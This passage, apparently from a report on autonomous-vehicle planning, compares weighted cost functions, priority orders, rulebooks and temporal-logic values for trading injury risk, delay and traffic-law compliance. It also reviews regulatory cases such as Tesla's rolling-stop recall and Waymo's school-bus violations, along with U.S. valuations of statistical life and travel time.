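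D may still be a good plan. If the modeller allows at most 9 seconds of delay and at most 4 seconds over the line, only B and D qualify, and D is the safer of the two. D may also be fairer. Under the coin toss, half the cyclists face a risk of 2.0 and half a risk of 0.3, while under D they all face 1.2. A weighted sum of expected totals cannot reflect that difference, so anyone who cares about it needs a separate measure of how risk is distributed.

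### A cost function that distributes risk

Geisslinger and colleagues built such measures into their trajectory planner. Their formula uses the risk $R_i$ and the harm $H_i$ that the planner has already estimated for each of $n$ road users. The planner adds a cost for risk to a cost for slow progress and a cost for discomfort. The cost for risk is itself a weighted sum built from four principles:

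$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

The first term, named after Bayes, is the average risk, $J_B=\frac1n\sum_i R_i$. Minimising it is the utilitarian part of the formula. The equality term $J_E$ is the difference in risk between two road users, averaged over all pairs. The maximin term, $J_M=(\max_i H_i)^{\gamma}$ with $\gamma\ge1$, depends on the worst harm anyone might suffer, regardless of its probability. It goes back to John Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst-off. The last term, $J_R$, reduces the weight given to people responsible for the danger.

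A preprint from December 2022 misprints the last term as $J_B$ instead of $J_R$, which would make the first and last terms cancel. The text around the formula describes a responsibility term, and an earlier version by Geisslinger and colleagues, from July 2022, has $J_R$ there.

In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) gives three hypothetical choices to show why he does not rely on a single principle. In each, applying one principle alone leads to an option that many people would reject.

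| Principle used alone | Option it selects | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | One person has a 50% chance of harm 1.0, the other no risk | Both have a 50% chance of harm 0.6 |
| Equality | Both are certain to suffer harm 1.0 | One has a 10% chance of harm 0.1, the other no risk |
| Maximin | One is certain to suffer harm 0.6, the other harm 0.5 | Both have a 50% chance of harm 1.0 |

Combining the principles helps only in the first two rows, where the equally weighted sum of the three costs is lower for the alternative. In the third row, the option on the left costs at most 0.55 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 1.25 for any value of $\gamma$, while the alternative costs 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 1.5, so the combined formula gives the same result as maximin alone.

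The exponent $\gamma$ has a large effect on the maximin cost. Traffic risks are about one in a million, while harm may be 0.06 or 0.2, so without an exponent the maximin term would be far larger than the others. In the earlier calculation, a car hitting the cyclist at 10 metres per second caused harm of 0.061. An exponent of 5 reduces this to about 0.8 millionths, which is comparable to the other terms. But if the car is travelling at 14 metres per second, harm is 0.23, and the same exponent makes the maximin cost about 760 times as high, although the harm itself is less than four times as high. Plans B and C receive the same maximin cost if the car passes at the same speed in both, even though a collision is far more likely under B.

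The responsibility term gives each road user a number $r_i$ from 0 up to but not including 1, and the planner discounts that person's risk accordingly. Responsibility can come from breaking a traffic rule. To detect this, the planner works out the area each road user could reach both physically and legally, and holds a cyclist, for example, responsible for a collision outside that area. Motorised road users also carry a small share of responsibility however they behave, because of their mass. Responsibility also depends on who had room to act, so a driver who runs into the car in front is responsible for the crash.

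This discount can go wrong. The 2022 preprints define $J_R$ as the plain sum $\sum_i r_iR_i$, while $J_B$ divides by the number of road users. Together, the two terms multiply person $i$'s risk by

$$w_B\left(\tfrac1n - r_i\right)$$

With two road users and a responsibility of 0.6, this factor is $-0.1\,w_B$. On these two terms alone, the planner would gain by putting the responsible person in more danger. Geisslinger warns in his thesis that a negative responsibility cost could amount to punishing people, and he divides $J_R$ by $n$ as well. The factor becomes $\frac{w_B}{n}(1-r_i)$, which is always positive, so the planner gives less weight to the responsible person's safety but is never rewarded for reducing it.

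### Maximum acceptable risk

The planner applies the weights only after sorting its candidate trajectories into four levels. The lowest level holds trajectories that the car physically cannot follow. The second holds those that lead to a collision, and the third holds those that exceed a limit called the maximum acceptable risk. The top level holds valid trajectories, which have none of these faults. The planner always chooses from the highest level that contains any trajectories. If there are valid ones, it compares them by risk, progress and comfort. If there are none, it minimises risk alone. It repeats this procedure at each time step.

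Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate the maximum acceptable risk with a car that stays behind cyclists because overtaking would exceed it. They do not propose a figure for this limit, but they regard the current safety of human drivers as a first indication. They point out that society already accepts unstated limits of this kind, for instance when an authority sets a speed limit that balances risk against traffic flow.

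This design combines the strengths of limits and weights, but the planner's behaviour can change abruptly at the limit. With a limit of 0.5 injuries per million and the weights used above, plans A and C are both acceptable in dry weather, and the planner chooses C. If rain triples every risk, A rises to 0.6 and C to 0.9. The weighted sum would still narrowly favour C, by 110 to 120, but both plans now exceed the limit, so the planner considers only risk and follows the cyclist, however long that takes. An honest explanation for staying behind would have to include the fact that the planner ignored delay, because a passenger who knows the usual weights would expect the car to pull out.

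### Simulated drives with different planners

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from the United States, Europe and China. Some were recordings of real traffic, and others were made by hand to be especially dangerous. The tests compared their "ethical" planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the risk to the car itself and a "standard" one that did not consider risk. The ethical planner gave equal weight to all the principles tested.

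Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the comparison uses the 100 highest risks in each group of road users. The standard planner produced the highest risks for everyone. The ethical and selfish planners exposed the car to similar risks, but the ethical planner exposed other road users to much less risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The accidents in the simulations only partly matched this pattern, since harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners.

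The test left out the responsibility principle. The other vehicles in these scenarios follow fixed paths whatever the car does, so one may slowly drive into the back of it. Assigning responsibility makes little sense when only one party can avoid a crash. The results therefore support at most the other three principles.

In his thesis, Geisslinger repeated the comparison with weights from an online survey: 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. The average risk to the car was about 50% higher under the ethical planner than under the selfish one. Harm in each accident was measured from 0 to 1. Over all 2,000 scenarios, the ethical planner caused 0.51 more harm to the car's side than the selfish one and 0.84 less to others, a net reduction of 0.33 out of a total of about 15. A planner that minimised only average risk caused slightly less harm still, with a total of 14.90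 against 15.21 for the ethical planner. Equality and maximin therefore seem to add some harm overall, as one would expect of principles concerned with who bears a risk. But these differences are small, and so few accidents occurred that chance could explain them.

The weight of risk against speed matters more to a passenger who wants to know why the car waited, but the survey did not cover it. In the thesis, Geisslinger set the weights for speed, lane keeping and overall risk by experiment and kept them fixed throughout, and he says he did not optimise them.

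### Priority orders

A modeller who rejects any exchange rate between injuries and seconds can rank the values instead. In a priority order, the planner compares plans on the most important value first and uses the next only to break ties. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter, then the second.

When injury risk has first priority, the car follows the cyclist, because A's risk is 0.2 and C's is 0.3. It would do so even if following took an hour or the difference in risk were a thousand times smaller. The explanation can simply be "Staying behind was the safest option", without any amounts, because only the order of the risks matters.

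When delays are long, a priority order that puts safety first can choose a different plan from a weighted sum with a very large weight on injuries. With the other weights unchanged, the weighted sum ranks A above C once the weight on injuries exceeds 400. If following takes ten minutes, the weight has to exceed 5,800. Longer delays require still larger weights, so no finite weight gives the same answer as the priority order for every possible delay.

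Ties are rare when measures are exact numbers, so the first value in the order usually determines which plan is chosen. In the cyclist example, a strict order can never select C, the plan many drivers would choose, because C does not come first on any measure.

The usual remedy is a threshold. If the modeller treats any risk up to 0.5 as acceptable, A and C count as equally safe, and the next value in the order determines the choice. The car stays behind if that value is legal compliance and crosses the line if it is time. The passenger can now learn both which plans were safe enough and which value determined the choice between them.

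The threshold also makes the planner ignore risks below it. Suppose the cyclist is about to turn off, and following would take only 11 seconds. If time comes second in the priority order, the car still crosses the line, because C takes 10 seconds. This saves one second but raises the risk by half and adds five seconds of illegal driving.

A planner that ignores small differences in risk can end up with no best plan, a problem that a fixed threshold avoids. Suppose it ranks injuries first and time second, and treats two plans as equally safe if their risks differ by no more than 1.0. C then beats A because it is quicker, D beats C by two seconds, and B beats D by three. But A beats B, because B's risk is 1.8 higher. Every plan loses to another, so the plan the car follows depends on the order in which the planner compares them.

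### Rulebooks

With a strict ranking, the modeller must decide which of any two values is more important. The rulebooks of Censi and colleagues allow a partial ranking, in which two rules may have the same rank or no ranking relative to each other. Each rule still scores how badly a drive violates it. Drive $x$ is at least as good as drive $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, there is a higher-ranked rule that $x$ violates less.

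Their example is a car with an obstacle in its lane and four possible trajectories. Three of the four rules are simplified to yes-or-no scores, where 1 is a violation. The fourth is to keep the path short.

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Passes too close | Length of path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | second longest |
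| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

Not getting blocked ranks highest and path length lowest. Keeping to the lane and keeping a distance rank in between, with no order between them. Trajectory b is better than a because it is better on the top rule and worse only in length. The top rule also makes c and d better than a. Trajectories c and d differ only in length, so c is better than d because it is shorter.

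Under the rulebook, trajectories b and c are incomparable, which is different from being equally good. Trajectory b passes too close, and the only rule ranked above distance is the one about getting blocked, on which b and c are equal. Trajectory c crosses the lane boundary, and it does no better than b on any rule ranked above that one.

If the modeller ranks lane keeping above distance, the order from best to worst becomes b, c, d, a. If distance ranks higher, it becomes c, d, b, a. Censi and colleagues regard the gap as an advantage, because it leaves developers free to settle details that the rulebook's writers do not care about. But the choice between b and c matters to a cyclist, because b squeezes past within the lane, as plan B does, while c crosses the boundary, as plan C does. If the rulebook leaves that choice open, an explanation based on it has to make clear that the rules did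 not determine the choice, and identify who or what did.

Censi and colleagues show that a modeller can refine a rulebook in three ways without reversing any existing preference: by ranking two rules that had no order between them, by merging rules of equal rank, and by adding a new rule at the bottom. The merged rule may be a weighted sum, so rulebooks can contain weights within a rank. A country that adopts an international rulebook can add a rule about local courtesy at the bottom without reversing existing preferences, but adding a safety rule near the top may reverse some of them.

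The choice of what to rank can also have surprising effects. In another of their examples, a car cannot stop in time and must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle. If the rulebook ranks collisions that are the car's own fault above collisions that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. The explanation that the car avoided being at fault would be correct even if staying in the lane did more harm.

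### Relaxing rules in order

A rulebook only ranks trajectories, so the car also needs a way to find one. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that does this. The controller first treats every rule as a constraint. If it cannot satisfy them all, it relaxes rules according to their priority, keeping violations as small as it can, until it finds a manoeuvre. It never relaxes the physical limits on steering and braking. For example, if a pedestrian steps into the road, the car may be unable to avoid a collision, stay in its lane and keep above the minimum speed all at once. It then slows down or leaves its lane, because avoiding the collision has the highest priority.

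This procedure addresses the main weakness of constraints by specifying which limit the controller should relax. But the modeller must rank any two rules or treat them as equally important, which rules out gaps like the one between trajectories b and c. The list of relaxed rules also provides much of an explanation, namely that the car crossed the line because no manoeuvre satisfied every rule and the rule against crossing it was among the least important.

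Xiao and colleagues use the same procedure to judge a drive afterwards. A drive fails if the controller can find another one that violates the priorities less. If someone accuses the car of breaking a rule unnecessarily, investigators can show them either a better manoeuvre or the result of a search that did not find one. The failed search is weaker evidence, because it may have missed a better manoeuvre.

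### Ranked values in temporal logic

Priority orders also suit values that a plan either satisfies or does not. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) write values as formulas in temporal logic, such as "never do anything dangerous" or "eventually reach the destination", and sort them into priority levels. At each level, a plan wins if it satisfies every value the other plan does and at least one more. The planner moves to the next level only if both plans satisfy the same values. Alternatively, it can compare how many values each plan satisfies.

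In one example, a robot delivering blood in a hospital finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. Its most important value is never to be dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. Its goals are to arrive and to arrive without delay. The modeller sets a number called the degree of morality, which determines where these goals rank among the values.

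For a routine delivery, the goals rank last, so the robot asks. When the delivery is urgent, the modeller ranks them above not annoying people, and the robot sounds the horn. Near the operating theatre, it asks even when the delivery is urgent, because avoiding danger still ranks above the goals. Grandi and colleagues recommend restricting the degree of morality so that no goal can outrank safety.

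They argue that this method makes explanations easy because one value, or one set of values, always decides between two plans. But if each plan satisfies a value that the other violates, and both values are at the same priority level, neither plan's set of satisfied values contains the other's, so the method does not decide between them. Grandi, Lorini and Parker acknowledge this in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* and note that counting values avoids the problem. However, counting gives every value at a level the same weight.

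In an example from the same work, changing the order of a robot's values changes its best plan. The robot has one toy and is looking after two children. Its values, from most to least important, are that each child should have a toy, that nobody should take a toy from anyone else, and that both children should have the same number of toys. With this order, the best plan is to give the toy to one of the children. If the first and last values swap places, the best plan is for the robot to keep the toy, so that both children have none.

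Comparing two plans takes little computing time in this framework, even for long plans. Checking whether a better plan exists is much harder, and belongs to a class of problems with no known method that is always fast. A robot can therefore quickly answer "why this plan and not mine?", but may be unable to guarantee that its own plan is the best.

Grandi and colleagues concede that their framework is less suited to values that a plan can satisfy to different degrees. A modeller can still apply it to the car behind the cyclist by turning each measure into a yes-or-no condition, for example an injury risk of at most 0.5 per million, a delay of at most 15 seconds, and no crossing of the line.

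| Plan | Safe enough | Quick enough | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes |
| B | no | yes | yes |
| C | yes | yes | no |
| D | no | yes | no |

If safety ranks first, speed second and legality third, the planner chooses C. It can explain this choice without weights: "Crossing the line with a wide gap was the only way to pass safely without a long delay." Plan D never wins, because C satisfies everything that D does and is also safe enough. However, the thresholds now have as much influence as the weights had. If the modeller lowers the injury limit from 0.5 to 0.25, only A is safe enough, and the car stays behind the cyclist even though the values are ranked in the same order.

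## Whether a legal rule may be weighed against other values

People can have more or less safety and time, and most will trade some of one for enough of the other. Legislators make traffic rules so that drivers do not have to weigh the same trade-off on every trip. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz called such a rule an exclusionary reason, a reason to disregard certain other reasons. If the ban on crossing a solid line excludes saving time as a reason to cross, a driver who crosses to save fifty seconds is at fault even if the delay would have done more harm than the crossing.

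However, few rules exclude every competing reason. Before deciding how a planner should treat a rule, a modeller has to find out what the rule forbids, what it is for, and which exceptions the law makes.

### Wording, purpose and exceptions

In Great Britain, a driver may not cross double white lines if the nearer line is solid. The rule is meant to keep drivers out of the oncoming lane where they cannot see far enough ahead to overtake safely. But the law lets a driver cross to avoid an accident, to pass a stationary vehicle, or to overtake a cyclist riding at no more than 10 mph. The Highway Code adds that the road must be clear for overtaking.

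In the earlier collision calculation, the cyclist was riding at 4 metres per second, or just under 9 mph, so plan C's five seconds over the line would not count as a violation on a clear British road. If the cyclist sped up to 5 metres per second, just over 11 mph, the same manoeuvre would be an offence. In Ohio, a driver with a clear view may cross a no-passing line to overtake a vehicle moving at less than half the speed limit, so plan C would be legal at either speed on a 30 mph road.

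If a modeller counts every second over the line as a violation and ignores the rule's exceptions, the planner will avoid something the law permits, and the explanation will include an offence that nobody committed. Some apparent conflicts between obeying the law and saving time disappear once the modeller encodes the whole rule.

Cooper and Levy (2022) write in *Fast or Accurate?* that safety may require crossing double lines to avoid a broken-down vehicle, even where this is inconsistent with state traffic law. They note that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, has acknowledged that automated vehicles need this flexibility.

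### Constraint, price or rank

Two situations show how the possible treatments differ. Censi and colleagues illustrate their rulebooks with the first, in which a car is too close to an obstacle to stop and can avoid it only by crossing a double solid line into an empty lane. In the second, the car behind the cyclist can cross the line to save time, and a limit on injury risk rules out plans B and D. Suppose the law makes no exception for either situation.

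If the line is a constraint, the car waits behind the cyclist, and in the other situation it hits the obstacle. There is a serious case for the constraint, even though that result looks absurd. Oncoming drivers rely on the line and cannot see the car's calculations. A manufacturer installs the same planner in thousands of cars, so the whole fleet repeats any bad judgement about when to break a rule. A planner is also especially likely to choose a violation when it has underestimated the danger, for example because its sensors missed an oncoming motorcycle.

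A modeller can write exceptions into the constraint, but only those that somebody thought of beforehand. For other cases, German law relies on a human supervisor. Under a 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act, a driverless vehicle that could continue only by breaking traffic law must stop safely. It then suggests manoeuvres to the supervisor, who can approve one. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* similarly proposes that developers specify both a ranking of values and the conditions under which the vehicle must hand over the decision. Handing over works when a car is stuck behind a parked van, but not when it is half a second from an obstacle, because there is no time to consult anyone.

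If crossing the line has a weight, the car crosses at 2 per second, the weight used earlier, and at any other weight below 8. At 20 per second, plan C totals 140 and the car stays behind the cyclist. But if following the cyclist took ten minutes, plan A would total 620 and the car would cross. As with injuries, a higher weight only lengthens the delay needed for the car to change its plan.

The best argument for weighing a legal rule against other values is that the planner can then compare a brief violation with a serious danger and keep the violation as small as possible. People do not drive as if every traffic rule were absolute, and companies can treat small fines as a running cost. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, reports that San Francisco issued 8,309 parking tickets to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, between January 2025 and mid-July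 2026. The fines came to $957,008, or about $115 each. These figures do not show that Waymo planned for the fines, but a large company could easily afford them. However, paying a fine does not make the parking legal or help the people whose way the car blocked.

A modeller who assigns a penalty to crossing the centre line must also say what the penalty represents. If it represents the danger of meeting an oncoming car, the planner counts that danger twice, because the injury measure already includes it. If it represents other drivers' ability to rely on the line, the modeller cannot derive it from crash data.

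Suryana and colleagues avoid that question by scoring compliance as a policymaker's preference. To ensure that the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist all count, they multiply each trajectory's score by a balance factor that falls to zero if any of the three has no weight. But the factor depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every trajectory and, when above zero, cannot change which one scores best. The driver's and cyclist's preferences can therefore still outweigh the policymaker's. A deeper objection is that lawmakers who ban overtaking have presumably already considered drivers' time and cyclists' safety, so weighing the ban against those interests counts them twice.

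If the rule against crossing the line is part of a ranking, the car may break it only for values that someone has ranked higher. Censi and colleagues rank avoiding collisions higher, so their car crosses the line to miss the obstacle. If the rule ranks above saving time, the car behind the cyclist stays there however long it takes. People ordinarily judge lawbreaking in much the same way, excusing it in an emergency but not when someone is just in a hurry.

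| Treatment of the line | To avoid an obstacle | To save 50 seconds | To save nearly ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint without exceptions | hits the obstacle | stays | stays |
| Price of 2 per second | crosses | crosses | crosses |
| Price of 20 per second | crosses | stays | crosses |
| Ranked below collisions and above time | crosses | stays | stays |

In the first column, the car crosses under either penalty because the danger is so much greater. If hitting the obstacle carries even a 1 per cent chance of a serious injury, the penalty for hitting it is a million under the earlier weights.

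The ranking gives these results only if the higher rule is narrow, such as "avoid a collision that is otherwise certain". If the modeller ranks "lower injury risk" above the rule against crossing the line, even the smallest difference in risk decides the choice, as in any strict priority order. If plan C's risk were 0.19 per million manoeuvres, just below plan A's 0.2, the car would break the law by crossing the line to avoid one injury per hundred million manoeuvres.

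Someone also has to decide the order. Censi and colleagues would ideally leave priorities between conflicting rules to national regulation based on public discussion.

### What regulators have done

A clear example of a deliberate exception is the software Tesla released in October 2020, which let some of its cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. Tesla's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), lists seven conditions for this "rolling stop", including that the driver had enabled the function, the car detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was sufficient, and no road entering the intersection had a speed limit above 30 mph. Tesla had in effect written an exception meant to serve the purpose of a stop sign without following its wording.

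Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries connected with the function, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). Despite this and the function's safeguards, the company issued a voluntary recall after two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, disabling the function in 53,822 vehicles. The recall report describes the problem as a possible increase in the risk of collision, so the case does not settle whether breaking a traffic rule is a defect in itself.

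In most later cases, no company has said it intended the violation. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop arm. From May to November 2025, Atlanta's public schools reported six cases of Waymo cars driving past such buses. Videos obtained by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution show a Waymo crossing a double yellow line at least three times (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025).

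Waymo's recall filing, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, describes how a car could stop for a school bus and then drive on. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A stopped car could therefore classify itself as an obstruction, after which it "reasoned that it should proceed in order to cease impeding the other vehicle". This feature overrode a rule that protects children getting off the bus.

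Waymo changed the software in November 2025 and announced a recall the next month. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA has since begun to examine whether the change was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

Such a violation can also result from wrong information rather than from how the planner ranks its values. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) takes this account from preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board. Giving the rule more weight would not have prevented the violation,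 because the car was acting on the assistant's wrong answer.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* states that the robotaxi company Zoox found 62 instances between August and December 2025 in which its vehicles crossed a lane line "unnecessarily". That word suggests that Zoox considers some crossings necessary, and a ranked rule would allow those.

The largest inquiry concerns Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system, which still requires a driver to supervise it. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency opened the inquiry after 58 reported incidents, most commonly cars running red lights or entering opposing lanes. Some had crossed double yellow lines while going straight ahead. The incidents included 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* reports that complaints had risen to 62 by December 2025.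 In October 2026, NHTSA began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed speed limits in school zones. The agency has yet to decide whether to investigate, according to its *ODI Resume* (2026).

### Legal standards of driving

Most written standards for automated vehicles require compliance with traffic rules and set no rate at which a manufacturer may trade compliance for time. UN Regulation No. 157, from the vehicle regulation forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It requires an active system to comply with the traffic rules of the country it is driving in. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles also require compliance with local traffic rules.

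Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves more room to weigh legal rules against other values. Under the Act, a vehicle travels legally if it travels "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The government must also set safety principles that aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. The Act thus accepts that an automated vehicle will sometimes break a rule, but it does not authorise breaking one whenever doing so would save enough time.

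In the United States, states write the traffic rules and the federal government regulates vehicles. Cooper and Levy explain that manufacturers certify their own vehicles as safe and that the federal regulator, NHTSA, does not verify this before sale. NHTSA's strongest power is to have vehicles recalled afterwards.

### Who answers for a violation

Until July 2026, police in California could not ticket a driverless car for a moving violation, because tickets had to be issued to a licensed person. They can now send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. A state spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) explained that "the manufacturer is the entity responsible for correcting the behavior".

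A person who supervises the system is usually responsible for its behaviour. In the Tesla inquiry, NHTSA states that the driver remains fully responsible for obeying traffic law. The agency is therefore examining whether drivers had enough warning of the system's manoeuvres to step in. The British Act makes a licensed company responsible for how a self-driving vehicle behaves, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is in control.

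Intent rarely matters for a traffic ticket, since a driver who drifts over a solid line through inattention has still crossed it. But it can matter a great deal if an injured person claims punitive damages or a prosecutor alleges recklessness. A written planning penalty of 2 per second over the line would then be awkward evidence, because it would show that the manufacturer foresaw violations and accepted them to save time, though not that anyone wanted the car to break the law.

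Courts have punished this kind of reasoning. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over the design of a car's fuel tank, citing evidence that Ford had delayed correcting the design after balancing human lives against profits.

A ranked rule would be easier to defend, because ranking the line above saving time shows that the manufacturer refused to trade one for the other. Tesla's seven conditions would be harder to defend than a weight, because they specify exactly when the car should break the rule. A company might try to avoid the problem by letting a program learn from examples instead of writing down weights. The car could still break the law to save time, but an injured person would find it harder to prove that the company knew this.

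### Who is owed an explanation

Regulators have the strongest claim to an explanation. American recall reports describe the defect, its risk and its cause, which is why Tesla's seven conditions are public. NHTSA can also demand information. Its request about Tesla's traffic violations defines the company to include employees, contractors and lawyers who have worked on the design, analysis or testing related to the alleged defect since 2016.

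California requires manufacturers to report the details of each incident within 72 hours, or 24 hours in serious cases, according to Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026). The safety researcher Phil Koopman says there that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, but that a record of violations lets the regulator act on patterns. Such a record would also help to show how much time a planner must save before it breaks a rule. One crossing could be a mistake, but a thousand crossings that each saved at least forty seconds would suggest a threshold of about forty seconds.

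Accident investigators can usually demand information too, but for a different purpose. The British Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, without assigning blame.

A passenger who only wants to know why the car pulled out has a much weaker claim to an explanation. The EU AI Act imposes duties of transparency and record-keeping on high-risk AI systems, but Article 2 exempts vehicles covered by EU type-approval law from nearly all of them. The European Commission must take these duties into account when it writes future type-approval rules for AI safety components. The duties therefore have no set start date for cars and will bind manufacturers only once those rules include them. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions covers other uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

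An injured cyclist has a better chance of obtaining evidence, because under the EU's new Product Liability Directive a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence to a claimant who has presented a plausible case. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Cooper and Levy argue that regulators should be able to examine a car's trade-offs before anyone is hurt. They focus on the trade-off between accuracy and how quickly the car decides. Its sensors may give conflicting readings about whether a pedestrian is ahead, and resolving the conflict takes time. On an empty country road the car may be safer if it waits for a more accurate picture, but on a busy street the wait could be fatal. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian after failing for more than six seconds to establish whether she was in its path. Cooper and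 Levy think that the car could probably have slowed down safely and that doing so might well have saved her, although they note that other errors contributed, including an inattentive backup driver.

Cooper and Levy argue that such settings determine how a car balances safety against efficiency. If policymakers dismiss the settings as technical details, manufacturers choose that balance without public debate. Cooper and Levy therefore want computer scientists to build tools that show regulators how a car balances the two, so that regulators can set standards in advance and investigate crashes. They answer the objection that such standards would hold back innovation by arguing that manufacturers' duty to make safe vehicles has encouraged inventions such as seat belts and airbags.

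The argument is even stronger for the weight a planner gives to obeying the law, because the company that sets this weight decides how far a public rule binds its own cars. Tools alone would not be enough, because NHTSA would also need broader powers to impose standards before sale, as Cooper and Levy acknowledge. But if regulators required manufacturers to measure and report how their cars trade legality for time, a company would gain nothing by not writing down its weights.

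## Where the weights can come from

The weights used so far (100 for injuries, 1 for delay and 2 for time over the line) were invented. Asking people which value matters most is not enough to set better ones, because a weight is an exchange rate between two units and not a degree of importance. If a modeller counts injuries per thousand manoeuvres instead of per million, the planner needs a weight of 100,000 instead of 100 to make the same choices, although nobody cares more about safety. Most people will say that safety matters most, but two drivers could both sincerely say this even if one would wait a minute to avoid the extra risk of plan C and the other only five seconds.

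*Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a traveller who considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability and must choose between two routes. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. With efficiency weighted double, the totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the motorway, so the traveller takes the motorway even though it scores worse on efficiency. Suppose the efficiency scores are hours of travel and someone converts them to minutes without changing the weights. The totals become −218 and −253.2, and the traveller takes the city route instead.

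Some systems store weights as ratings of importance. In *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh simulate people deciding whether to wear a mask. In their example, health is rated 0.6 and privacy 0.4 during a pandemic, and the ratings are swapped in normal times. The program multiplies each rating by a payoff the modellers chose, so the ratings have meaning only relative to those payoffs. If the modellers doubled every payoff for privacy, privacy would count for more than health during the pandemic, even with the same ratings.

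### Official prices for safety and time

Governments put prices on safety and time to decide which roads to build and which rules to adopt. The United States prices safety using the value of a statistical life, which the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) derives from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If someone would pay $1,000 to lower their annual risk of death by one in 10,000, then 10,000 such people would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The department stresses that this is a price for reducing risk and not for a life. It also assumes that people would pay twice as much for twice the reduction, which stops being true when the payment becomes a large part of their income.

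The evidence comes mainly from wages. Economists compare jobs with different death rates and estimate how much extra pay workers receive for the more dangerous ones, after allowing for other differences between the jobs. For its 2013 guidance, the department consulted five economists, who all advised it to use only recent wage studies based on a complete census of deaths at work. The department found 15 studies that used this census and averaged the estimates from nine of them, which gave $9.14 million in 2012 dollars.

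The choice of studies affected the result considerably. The department excluded two studies because it considered their estimates, $21.65 million and $36.17 million, implausibly high. Including them would have raised the average to about $12.7 million. It also excluded the only study of people who drive for a living, because that group was too narrow to represent the population.

Each year, the department adjusts the value for prices $P$ and real incomes $I$:

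$$\mathrm{VSL}_T=\mathrm{VSL}_0\cdot\frac{P_T}{P_0}\cdot\left(\frac{I_T}{I_0}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

The exponent is the percentage by which the value rises when real incomes rise by one per cent. Older estimates were 0.5 to 0.6 and newer ones were well above 1, and the department chose 1.0 as a moderate figure. From 2012 to 2015, prices rose by 3.23 per cent and real incomes by 1.79 per cent, which raised the value to $9.6 million.

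The U.S. Department of Transportation first set a value of a statistical life in 1993, at $2.5 million, according to its *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses* (2008). Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), a page the department has kept up to date, lists the latest value as $14.2 million for 2025.

The department uses fractions of this value for injuries. Studies of what people will pay to avoid an injury usually cover only an average injury that causes a lost day of work, so the fractions come from estimates of how much each type of injury reduces quality of life. A serious injury counts as 0.105 of a death, or about $1.49 million at the latest value. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (2025), which regulates lorries and buses, uses the same fractions but adds medical bills, lost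 productivity and other economic costs.

The department also prices travel time, as a share of earnings. *Travel Time* lists 50 per cent of the wage for local personal trips, 70 per cent for personal trips between cities and 100 per cent for business trips. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016) kept these percentages and updated only the earnings. The department's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) gives the current price for local personal travel as $21.80 per person per hour in 2024 dollars.

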